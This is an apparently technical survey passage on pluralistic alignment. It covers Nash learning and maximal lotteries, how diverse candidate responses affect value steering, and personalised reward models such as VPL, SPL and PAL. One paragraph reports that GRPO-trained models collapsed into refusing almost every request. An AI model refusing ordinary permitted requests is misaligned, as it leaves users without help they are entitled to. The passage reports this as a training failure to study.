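The probabilities must add up to one, which gives a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. B is the Borda winner but gets the smallest share, because the shares depend on how well each response does against the others in the mixture.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies this idea to whole policies. It replaces the reward model with a game between two policies, in which each does better the more often people prefer its responses to the other's. Training aims for the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing alone. In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both sides. For a single prompt without the penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

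Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D, even under a KL limit, whichever pairs the developer samples. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within the same limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Converting that win rate into a guarantee about utility introduces one factor of D. The corresponding proof for Borda compares both the Borda winner and the best response with the average candidate, which introduces the factor twice.

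In the 80–20 example, Nash learning without a penalty picks A, as Borda does, so its better worst case doesn't guarantee a better answer every time. Nash learning also doesn't give minorities a share of the responses. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, even if it wins by only 51 to 49. The lottery mixes responses only when majority preferences conflict, so disagreement between individuals isn't enough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* criticises both methods for favouring widely held opinions. It proposes working out which mixes of opinion could have produced the observed comparisons, then giving each opinion influence in proportion to its likely share of the population.

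Maximal lotteries handle duplicates better than reward training does. If an exact copy of a response is added, the two share the probability that the original had alone. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still alter the lottery, however close they are. If a reworded version of the winning response beats the original by 50.1 to 49.9 and also beats everything else, it receives all of the original's probability, though users would hardly notice the difference.

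In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ran a rare test based on human ratings, though of coffee rather than text. They simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, then measured welfare with the held-out ratings. For each of six overlapping groups, such as parents or coffee experts, they compared the trained policy with the best single lottery for that group. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning, against 1.12 for a lottery that ignored the data and served all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised average welfare across the whole population but left some groups worse off. Letting the lottery depend on people's group memberships reduced the worst-served group's average distortion to 1.08. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated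 higher. The theoretical limit on distortion is infinite in that case, so typical losses may be far smaller than the worst case. A tight KL limit also kept every policy fairly close to the equal mix.

Evidence from language models is more limited. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes Nash learning experiments on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with preferences supplied by another trained model rather than by people.

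In *EGGROLL-IPO* (2026), Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues want a population to train a shared model by contributing its own prompts, computing power and preferences. They build on EGGROLL, an evolution strategy in which each participant tries a small random change to the model and sends back a single number, the change's fitness. The changes with high fitness shape the next version. If fitness is +1 for a preferred response and −1 for a rejected one, the process reproduces Borda. The researchers therefore calculate fitness with the loss from online identity preference optimisation (IPO), which they argue steers the model towards the maximal lottery.

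Three controlled experiments tested how the method handles cyclic preferences, whether an irrelevant third option affects the result, and whether training converges when the model writes whole sequences. The method did better than the ±1 version in all three, with the same optimiser. None of the experiments used real annotators' judgements for training. Independence from a third option also has a limited meaning here. In the cycle above, removing C doesn't change the 65% majority for A over B, but it raises A's share of the lottery from 50% to 100%.

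## How the choice of candidate responses limits learning

Any rule for combining votes can only rank responses that annotators had the chance to compare. Their choices can reveal a preference only if at least one of the offered responses satisfies it and another doesn't. Suppose all four candidate replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" are secular. If a devout mourner and a secular mourner both pick the warmest one, their recorded choices are identical, and the data don't show whether the devout mourner would have preferred a religious reply.

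The same limit appears in the loss function. Suppose a response's score is w₁ · (warmth) + w₂ · (mentions of faith). If no candidate response mentions faith, w₂ drops out of the score differences used in training. Any value of w₂, positive or negative, then fits the labels equally well, however many the developer collects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore first describes the preferences each dataset can measure, then those its annotators express.

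### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary candidate responses leave out things that people want in the study that introduced Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked a favourite from four short responses. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four responses. One was its default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced.

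For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values put economic and physical security first, and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values stress autonomy, diversity, the environment and a say in decisions.

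Each choice scored 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. Scores spread widely on both sides of 0.5 in all five countries, and the distributions looked much alike, so the variation was mostly within countries.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged how each answer compared with the balanced response that people had seen. On the responses written for the survey, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored above 0.5 on both dimensions. Zhang and colleagues count a person's preferences as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension, and they report that the models matched only 41% of people.

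That figure is weaker evidence of unmet demand than it seems. It excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which many people evidently liked: participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, where picking at random would give 25%. An American participant saw about seven prompts per dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common, and the exclusion left only about three of those choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would have about a 40% chance of averaging 0.5 or more on both dimensions. If the lowest model scores were at or just below 0.5, a population with no stable values would have produced roughly the same figure. Comparing each person's score on half of the prompts with their score on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects stable preferences.

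How uniform the models appear also depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the choice of baseline, models and questions. Here the baseline is a set of balanced responses that the researchers picked, and a slightly more secular set would have placed every model closer to the traditional end. Some of the models also shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

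### How often four candidates include a different value

For preference data, it is more useful to measure how often a set of four candidates includes at least one response with a given value. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four English answers independently from the same model, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. People who passed over the default answer chose traditional responses about as often as secular ones, but most sets would have given them no traditional response to choose. This holds even if their choices varied from prompt to prompt.

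If all prompts were alike, 15% coverage would mean that a model writes a traditional answer about 4% of the time. A developer would then need about 23 independent samples per prompt to reach 60% coverage. Raising the temperature, which makes each choice of word more random, did not reliably help. It changes the wording more than the values. For example, GPT-4o gave four answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind.

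As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They implemented it by asking one model for all the candidates at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. One of GPT-4o's new replies to the procrastinator agreed that life isn't all about productivity, while another suggested spending five minutes on the task first.

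### Training on three sets of candidates

To find out whether the candidates affect what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and paired them with three sets of responses:

1. Independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B.
2. PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models.
3. Negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B.

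They discarded the human ratings. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge compared the candidates in pairs and marked as preferred the one that best expressed that value.

The team then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest was to include ten prompts with their preferred responses in the model's instructions. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. The third and fourth followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO and GRPO, respectively. For GRPO, the judge rewarded a new answer if it expressed the value more strongly than a randomly chosen candidate for the same prompt.

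Finally, the same judge compared each steered model's answers with those of the original model, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows win rates averaged over the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
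| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates as rising from near chance to around 70–90%. Of the 24 fine-tuning runs on negatively correlated candidates, 16 fell in that range, seven fell below it, mostly for secular-rational values, and one reached 95.8%. Giving the model examples in its instructions worked less consistently. When those examples were negatively correlated, win rates ranged from 43% to 86%, and for survival values the smaller model did worse with these examples than with PRISM's original responses.

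Win rates close to chance can come from many ties rather than an even split of wins and losses. For secular-rational values, the standard errors with independently sampled candidates are so small that the judge must have called a tie on about nine in ten prompts or more, which means those models had barely changed. Models did learn something about survival values from PRISM's original responses, which were sampled from 21 models. The smaller model's win rate of 61.6% after DPO and its standard error imply that it won on about 26% of prompts, lost on 3% and tied on the rest. Sampling from 21 models therefore helped with the values that a single model seldom expresses, but much less than asking one model for varied responses.

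In the GRPO comparison, models trained on independently sampled candidates tended to collapse into refusing requests, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger KL penalty, which complicates the comparison because it also limits how much a model can learn. But negatively correlated candidates still did better where the penalties were equal. For traditional values in the smaller model, GRPO reached 51% with independent samples from Llama and 83% with negatively correlated ones.

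### What a perfectly consistent judge leaves out

The same judge labelled the training data and evaluated the trained model, so the model only had to learn that judge's preferences, even though the judge agreed with hand labels only 85.8% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension. Noisy labels and disagreement between annotators therefore can't explain why training failed. The best explanation is that the candidates varied too little.

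The positive result is harder to extend to people, because the judge applied one criterion to every prompt, whereas an annotator with traditional values may choose an answer because it is shorter or has fewer mistakes. If annotators followed a value in only 60% of comparisons, the fitted gap would be about 0.41. If half the annotators favoured each value, a model trained on their pooled labels would learn no preference between the two, however varied the candidate responses were.

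A direct test would show the same annotators both kinds of candidates for the same prompts, then train one model on each set of choices. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test. They call their positive result comparatively weak because it covers only the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and they expect the best validation to come from later work with the released dataset.

### Variety or caricature

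A model asked for diverse values may write responses based on a stereotype of what traditional people like, which real traditional people might find condescending. Some of the published examples read like role play. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinator begins "As someone who values productivity", and a model steered towards secular-rational values twice called itself a critical thinker when answering a question about organic food. For the released dataset, Zhang and colleagues told Llama not to begin with phrases such as "From Y perspective", but a response without such a phrase can still be stereotyped.

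The win rates cannot answer this question, because the judge was asked only which response showed *more* of a value, so an exaggerated answer would beat a moderate one. The judge's instructions also associated survival values with an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance. A model could therefore score well by becoming less tolerant, even when the people it was meant to serve mainly wanted advice about saving money.

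It is somewhat reassuring that people in the survey often chose the value-laden responses over the balanced one. But the researchers had picked those responses by hand, partly for plausibility, and nobody makes that check when a model generates candidates during data collection. Annotators can reject a caricature if the set contains something better. If the only religious reply is clumsy, a devout annotator may choose a secular one, and training will treat that choice as a preference against religious replies. Letting annotators write the reply they wanted, as about 1,000 people did in a pilot for the survey, would reveal such gaps.

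### Training on the released human labels

Later studies have trained models on Community Alignment's human choices, with mixed results. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) used the English part of the dataset to train two small models with DPO. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers with those of a version trained only to imitate responses from the same dataset. Llama-3.2-1B won 70.7% of these comparisons after DPO, but Pythia-2.8B won only 35.9%, so preference training made that model's answers worse. On PRISM, the figures were 65.0% and 51.1%. GPT-4-Turbo judged general quality, so neither result shows whether the models learned a wider range of values. Imai and colleagues also found that the trained Llama model tended to favour the chosen responses less strongly for education groups with few annotators.

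In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) looked at values more directly. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the Indian annotators' choices and another on the Brazilians', then compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with each country's scores in a survey of managers' cultural values. Training brought the model's answers moderately closer to India's scores but not to Brazil's. This is a hard test for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues had found that preferences on everyday prompts varied mainly within countries, and pooling a country's annotators averages out most of that variation.

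Agarwal and colleagues also trained models for five countries on synthetic pairs in which the two responses took opposing sides. In blind comparisons with the models trained on Community Alignment, Indian evaluators picked the synthetic-data model's response as more typical of their country's values 62% of the time, and Brazilian evaluators did so 52% of the time. Asking evaluators what is "typical" may reward stereotypes, however. The five models also preserved only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles, even though the candidate responses contrasted sharply. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 30%, so DPO itself seems to remove some of the differences that varied candidates provide.

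There is better evidence that the labels reflect differences between individuals. Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' choices in Community Alignment more accurately when they weighted features of the responses separately for each annotator. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also fits separate preferences for 2,387 of the annotators, but does not train a language model on those preferences.

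Candidates that differ in values can still be alike in other ways, such as how much they agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade this agreement in three human preference datasets. In Community Alignment, the preferred response and its alternative received the same grade in 69.8% of pairs, compared with 39.6% in Anthropic's HH dataset. The preferred response agreed more with the user in 15.8% of the Community Alignment pairs and less in 14.3%.

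Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that sampling for diversity may better capture people's dislike of inappropriate agreement. Among untied pairs, the more agreeable response won about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in HH, so ties do not explain the whole difference between the datasets. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions. Seven in ten Community Alignment pairs provide no evidence about whether people like being agreed with, and a developer who wanted to find out would have to deliberately vary how much the candidate responses agree with the user.

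## Modelling groups and individual annotators

Varied candidate responses let annotators express different preferences, but a reward model that gives each response a single score still averages those preferences together. The alternative is to make the score depend on the annotator u as well, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y, u).

The most direct way to model individual annotators is to train a separate reward model for each one. *When Personalization Meets Reality* found this a strong baseline on datasets with thousands of comparisons per person. But PRISM averages only 19.5 examples per annotator, according to *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on so few would mostly learn noise, so most methods combine a person's own comparisons with other people's. These methods differ in what they assume people have in common.

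### A few types of annotator

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that a population consists of a few types of people, each with its own reward model. The data don't show who belongs to which type, so the algorithm has to work it out:

1. Start with one reward model per type.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.
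4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and divides the annotator between types accordingly. Suppose one type picks the longer response 80% of the time and another, equally common type picks it 30% of the time. An annotator who picks the longer response in four comparisons out of five belongs to the first type with probability 0.94. For an annotator who has made one comparison and picked the longer response, the probability is 0.73. MaxMin-RLHF would assign both annotators wholly to the first type. EM-DPO would weight their comparisons by 0.94 and 0.73 when training the first type's model, and by 0.06 and 0.27 when training the second's. It also trains one policy per type directly with DPO, without reward models.

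To show why types matter, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two groups with opposing tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. The last column below shows the average accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
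| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When majority annotators outnumber minority annotators ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer who tested it on a similar mix of people would still measure 69% accuracy, the same as for the balanced groups.

Once each type has its own reward model, a developer who wants a single policy must combine the models. Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly find the type with the lowest average reward and train the policy to serve it better. Like any rule that maximises the lowest score, this depends on the constant added to each type's scores, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose type 1 scores A at 5 and B at 3, while type 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher minimum, but adding 10 to both of type 2's scores gives A the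 higher minimum.

EM-DPO avoids this by minimising the largest regret, which is how much worse a type does than it would under a policy trained for that type alone. Whatever constants we add to the rewards, type 2 loses one point if the policy chooses A and type 1 loses two points if it chooses B, so A is the better single choice.

In tests on three pairs of simulated groups, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the starting model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's taste. A policy trained on a single reward model won 45% to 46% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. However, the clustering experiments used equal numbers of each type, so the fairer comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on balanced groups, which won 52% to 54%. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so MaxMin-RLHF's remaining advantage of two to eight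 points could be due to chance.

### Mixtures and learned vectors

An annotator can share one group's taste in length and another's in tone, so people may not fall into a few distinct types. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes each annotator as a mixture of a few prototypes. Each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and an annotator's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes. The closer a response is to that ideal, the more likely the annotator is to prefer it.

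Suppose responses differ only in length, and the two prototypes are 50 and 400 words long. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 400 = 155 words, and would tend to prefer a 100-word response to a 300-word one. The prototypes and the space stay fixed, so the developer needs to fit only the weights for a new annotator. A second version lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a long answer about grief and a short one about tax. LoRe, a method from 2025, similarly reduces how much must be fitted for each person by building their reward from a small set of shared reward functions.

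PAL did very well on data with built-in differences in preference. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images, then simulated groups that preferred different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices in the most divided version, against 75.4% for a single reward. On the TL;DR dataset, in which real annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the strict instructions given to annotators of such datasets, which leave little room for personal taste. A small gain would also be expected if most of the disagreement in the summary data were noise.

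P-DPO, which Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed in 2024 and Kirk and colleagues later tried on PRISM annotators, makes fewer assumptions about what people share. It gives each annotator a learned list of numbers, called a user embedding, which the network receives along with the prompt. *When Personalization Meets Reality* gives the loss for a reward model of this kind:

L = − average of [α ln P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x, u) + (1 − α) ln P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x, u₀)]

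The first part of the loss fits each comparison using the embedding of the annotator who made it, and the second fits the same comparison using a generic embedding u₀ shared by all annotators. The weight α sets the balance between them. At α = 0, this is ordinary pooled training. At α = 1, the generic embedding is never trained, so the model has no useful embedding for annotators who weren't in the training data. Values in between train both a personal and an average reward in one network.

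On the summary data, Li and colleagues' model reached 61.7% for annotators it had trained on and 60.7% for new ones, who got the generic embedding. If the two groups were equally predictable, the personal embeddings contributed at most one point. The model beat PAL by about two points, but it was a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, while PAL trained fewer than 600,000 parameters on top of a small frozen language model.

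### A hidden variable inferred from choices

An embedding of this kind has to be trained for each new person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which avoids this by training a second network, the encoder, to compute a person's vector from a handful of their comparisons.

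The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the vector, so it can express uncertainty about someone who has made few choices. Training has three steps:

1. Feed a set of comparisons by annotator h, written D_h, to the encoder.
2. Draw a vector z from the normal distribution q(z | D_h) that the encoder describes.
3. Use z in the reward model to predict the annotator's choices, and adjust both networks to increase

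average of ln σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − c · KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ N(0, 1))

(The σ in this formula is the logistic function.) The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, now with z in the score. The second is a charge for information about the person. It compares the encoder's distribution with a standard normal distribution, called the prior, which is what the model assumes about someone whose choices it has not received. For each number in z, the charge is

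½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Without it, the encoder could memorise each annotator's labels by giving every annotator a precise, isolated vector. The weight c is unrelated to the weight on the policy's KL penalty, though both are often called β.

VPL also estimates its uncertainty, which a developer can use to choose which comparison to show someone next. Poddar and colleagues used this to ask fewer questions. They also reported that VPL outperformed existing reward models by 10–25% on language data with conflicting users.

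### Posterior collapse

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, March 2026) reported that VPL often stops using z. The encoder's output drifts to μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everyone, so z becomes random noise. The reward model learns to ignore z, which leaves one average reward. Researchers had long known this failure, called posterior collapse, from other models with hidden variables.

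Kim and Kim give two reasons why the reward model learns to ignore the vector z. A few noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a useful vector, so early in training z is unreliable and the reward model does better without it. The reward model can also predict many choices from the full prompt and response alone. Once it ignores z, the encoder gets little signal from which to improve.

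Suppose half of the annotators choose long responses 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Without z, the best prediction is always 50%, and the average loss is 0.69. A reward model given each annotator's type could reduce this to 0.50. The main obstacle seems to be learning a useful z, rather than the penalty on the information in z. Kim and Kim multiply that penalty by c, which they set between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so even a penalty of 100 would add at most 0.003 to the loss. With two types of annotator, VPL also collapsed at the smallest value of c and recovered at the next smallest.

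Kim and Kim's main diagnostic is a swap test, which reverses every choice in one annotator's comparisons and gives the encoder both the original and reversed versions. The reversed version represents someone who disagrees with the annotator on every comparison, so a working encoder should produce a very different vector. The two outputs were almost identical in a collapsed run, but in a healthy run the mean changed from μ to about −μ while the variance stayed the same. The test needs no new labels, and any developer who trains such a model could run it. They also replaced z with random noise, which made no difference to a collapsed model's predictions.

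On a toy dataset about pets, VPL passed the swap test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and failed it with an 8-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that a stronger reward model needs z less, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The evidence on sparse data is less clear. When Kim and Kim cut the number of comparisons per annotator to between two and four, VPL made more use of its vector but was no more accurate than a pooled model.

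### The proposed repair

Their repair, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), builds the mirror pattern into training. It has three parts:

- **A penalty on the encoder.** The penalty is smallest when the swapped comparisons give a mean in exactly the opposite direction and the same pattern of variances.
- **A more flexible distribution.** A series of transformations reshapes the normal distribution into one that can have several peaks. What changes under a swap controls how far each transformation shifts z, and what stays the same controls how much it stretches z.
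- **A stronger connection to the reward.** The vector z rescales and shifts the reward model's representation of the text, so its influence can grow or shrink with how informative it is.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Active" is the share of the 1,024 numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between annotators.

| Method | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active |
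|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapses completely and SPL gains about five points. With two types, VPL doesn't collapse but still has no real advantage over the pooled model. An active vector is therefore necessary for personalisation but doesn't guarantee it. VPL's weak results also fit poorly with the large gains that Poddar and colleagues reported, since the data come from their own benchmark. However, the two teams may have used different base models and settings.

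The swap penalty gives the method its name but did little by itself. In the four-type test with the larger model, the vector still fully collapsed when the penalty was used alone. The flexible distribution alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding either of the other parts raised it to 62.1%.

There is also reason to doubt the mirror rule for real people, because it is exact only when people have no preferences in common, and most preference data contain many shared preferences. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2, and one person also gives length a weight of 1. Reversing all of that person's choices describes someone with weights of −2 and −1, who prefers inaccurate answers. Changing the sign of z would reverse only the weight on length, because the weight on accuracy comes from the shared reward. To reverse both, z would have to change the weight on accuracy by −4, although it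 had added nothing to it before.

Kim and Kim tested SPL only on simulated annotators. Each one always picks the response that GPT-4 had scored higher on a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, so the annotators are perfectly consistent and differ from one another in one known respect. SPL held up well when 25% of the labels were flipped, with the smaller model reaching 61.4% accuracy. Reducing the number of labels hurt it more, and with two to four comparisons per annotator, its lead over the pooled model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2.

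### Describing the annotator in words

A language model already has some idea of what a "curious learner" might like, so a written description could need fewer comparisons than a vector. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, generate such a description, or persona, in three steps:

1. A language model guesses which response the person chose and explains why. The method keeps the explanations that led to a correct guess, tries this on ten random subsets, and selects the set that best predicts some held-back comparisons.
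2. The model summarises the selected explanations in a persona.
3. With the persona as context, the method searches in the same way for the person's most informative past comparisons, which it adds to the prompt as examples.

The selection steps are unreliable when a person has made few comparisons. If the method holds back three comparisons to test explanations, a useless explanation will get all three right one time in eight, and at least one of ten independent useless explanations will do so 74% of the time.

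Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against PRISM annotators' own statements of what they wanted from a model. Another model judged that 56.1% of the personas written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the right person. When the researchers paired personas with random people, it judged that 46–47% matched. The personas contain personal information, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

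Kim and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary of 41 attributes, such as "concise" or "emotional", in place of free text. Their method, Drift, measures how emotional a response is by comparing its probability under two instructions to the same model:

attribute score = ln π(y | x, "You are an emotional AI assistant") − ln π(y | x, "You are an AI assistant")

For each attribute, Drift subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averages the differences over a person's comparisons. It then scales the averages so that their squares add up to one, which gives the person's weights. If the averages are 3 for "concise" and −4 for "emotional", the weights are 0.6 and −0.8. To write for this person, Drift adjusts a frozen language model's probability for each next word in proportion to the weights, without training any model.

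The weights are easy to interpret but don't separate personal tastes from common ones. One PRISM annotator, who used language models for language learning, got a high weight for "concise" and low weights for "old-fashioned" and "proverb". Kim and colleagues connect this profile to language learning, but many people with no interest in languages would also dislike old-fashioned responses and proverbs. Subtracting the average annotator's weights would show how this annotator's tastes differ from the average.

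### From simulated annotators to real ones

*When Personalization Meets Reality* explains why simulated annotators make personalisation look easy. The last column of the table shows how often each annotator agrees with the majority, which is roughly the best a single shared reward could achieve.

| Dataset | Annotators | Items with any disagreement | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposing instructions | 100% | 51–59% |
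| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models acting as people | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR summaries | 5 people | 49% | 81–87% |

On P-SOUPS, a shared reward can do little better than chance, so any method that identifies the annotator does much better. The gap between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. The method with user embeddings did best, beating separate models for each person by up to 6%. On the summaries, methods can improve on a shared reward by at most 19 points, some of which are noise, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

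*When Personalization Meets Reality* also found that, after a reward model was trained on individual preferences in the simulated data, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Scores for the model trained on real summaries stayed largely stable. The datasets with large gains from personalisation also had large declines on these tests, perhaps because both require the model to change a lot from its starting point.

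Ryan and colleagues made the broadest comparison on real people, using data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five language model judges disagreed. The last filter makes the test harder than ordinary preference data. The test set had 378 people from PRISM and 89 from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the share of choices predicted by methods built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 95% confidence intervals. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a separate network to predict a person's choices from a few earlier ones.

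| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge, nothing about the person | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 67.3% ± 5.5 | 63.1% ± 1.7 |

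The pooled reward model, which receives no information about who is choosing, outperforms every dedicated personalisation method. Its 64.3% on PRISM was measured on comparisons held out from training, but the training data included other comparisons by the same people.

The comparison in the table puts VPL and PAL at a disadvantage because they had less training data than the pooled model. The pooled model trained on the unfiltered data, which has about 23,000 entries from Chatbot Arena. VPL and PAL need several comparisons per person, so they used the filtered benchmark, which has only 23 training users from that site. Their low scores may reflect the amount of data more than the methods. The judges were also at a disadvantage, since the filter removed the pairs on which judges tend to agree.

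The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, since they show the same kind of model trained with and without personas. Across three model sizes and both datasets, personas changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margins of error.

SynthesizeMe helped the judges, though they remained weaker than the pooled model. With the 70-billion-parameter model on PRISM, adding examples of a person's past choices raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. But the gain could come from information about what PRISM annotators generally like. Giving the judge another annotator's examples would show how much of the gain is personal. Demographic details were less useful, helping the smallest judge by about three points but not helping the largest.

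Drift appears to do better on PRISM. For one annotator, it reached 70% accuracy with 50 examples, while reward models trained on the same person's data stayed near chance. But the test covered only six people, chosen because each had more than 50 comparisons, and the baseline was a small reward model that could not be expected to do well with one person's few examples. A pooled model would be the relevant comparison, particularly because Drift's attributes also capture tastes that most people share. Kim and colleagues tested the writing of new answers only with simulated personas, where Drift beat the plain model 61–63% of the time.

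### What nineteen comparisons can support

If someone prefers A to B 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will mispredict 20% of their choices between the two. *When Personalization Meets Reality* puts the upper limit for human consistency at 0.9, but takes this figure from survey reliability standards rather than measuring it on preference data.

The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who repeated 68% of their choices suggest a lower ceiling on accuracy. If they were equally inconsistent on every pair, a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. If they were instead certain about 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest, they would still repeat 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. Any other pattern of inconsistency gives a ceiling between these two. If PRISM annotators are about as consistent, personalisation could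 add at most 4 to 16 points to the pooled accuracy of 64%.

The number of separate tastes a person has determines how much of that gap 19 comparisons can close. A rough calculation uses Raj's weight ω = τ²/(τ² + V), the share of a person's apparent difference from the average that is worth keeping. It assumes that shared and personal tastes both follow normal distributions, and that personal tastes are spread evenly over d unrelated features. Matching a repeat rate of 68% and a pooled accuracy of 64% requires a τ² of about 2.2. Perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would then give 76% accuracy. Each comparison carries information of about 0.16, the average of p(1 − p) at that repeat rate, so V = d/(0.16 × 19).

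| Separate tastes (d) | Share of personal variation recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 69% |
| 100 | 6% | 65% |

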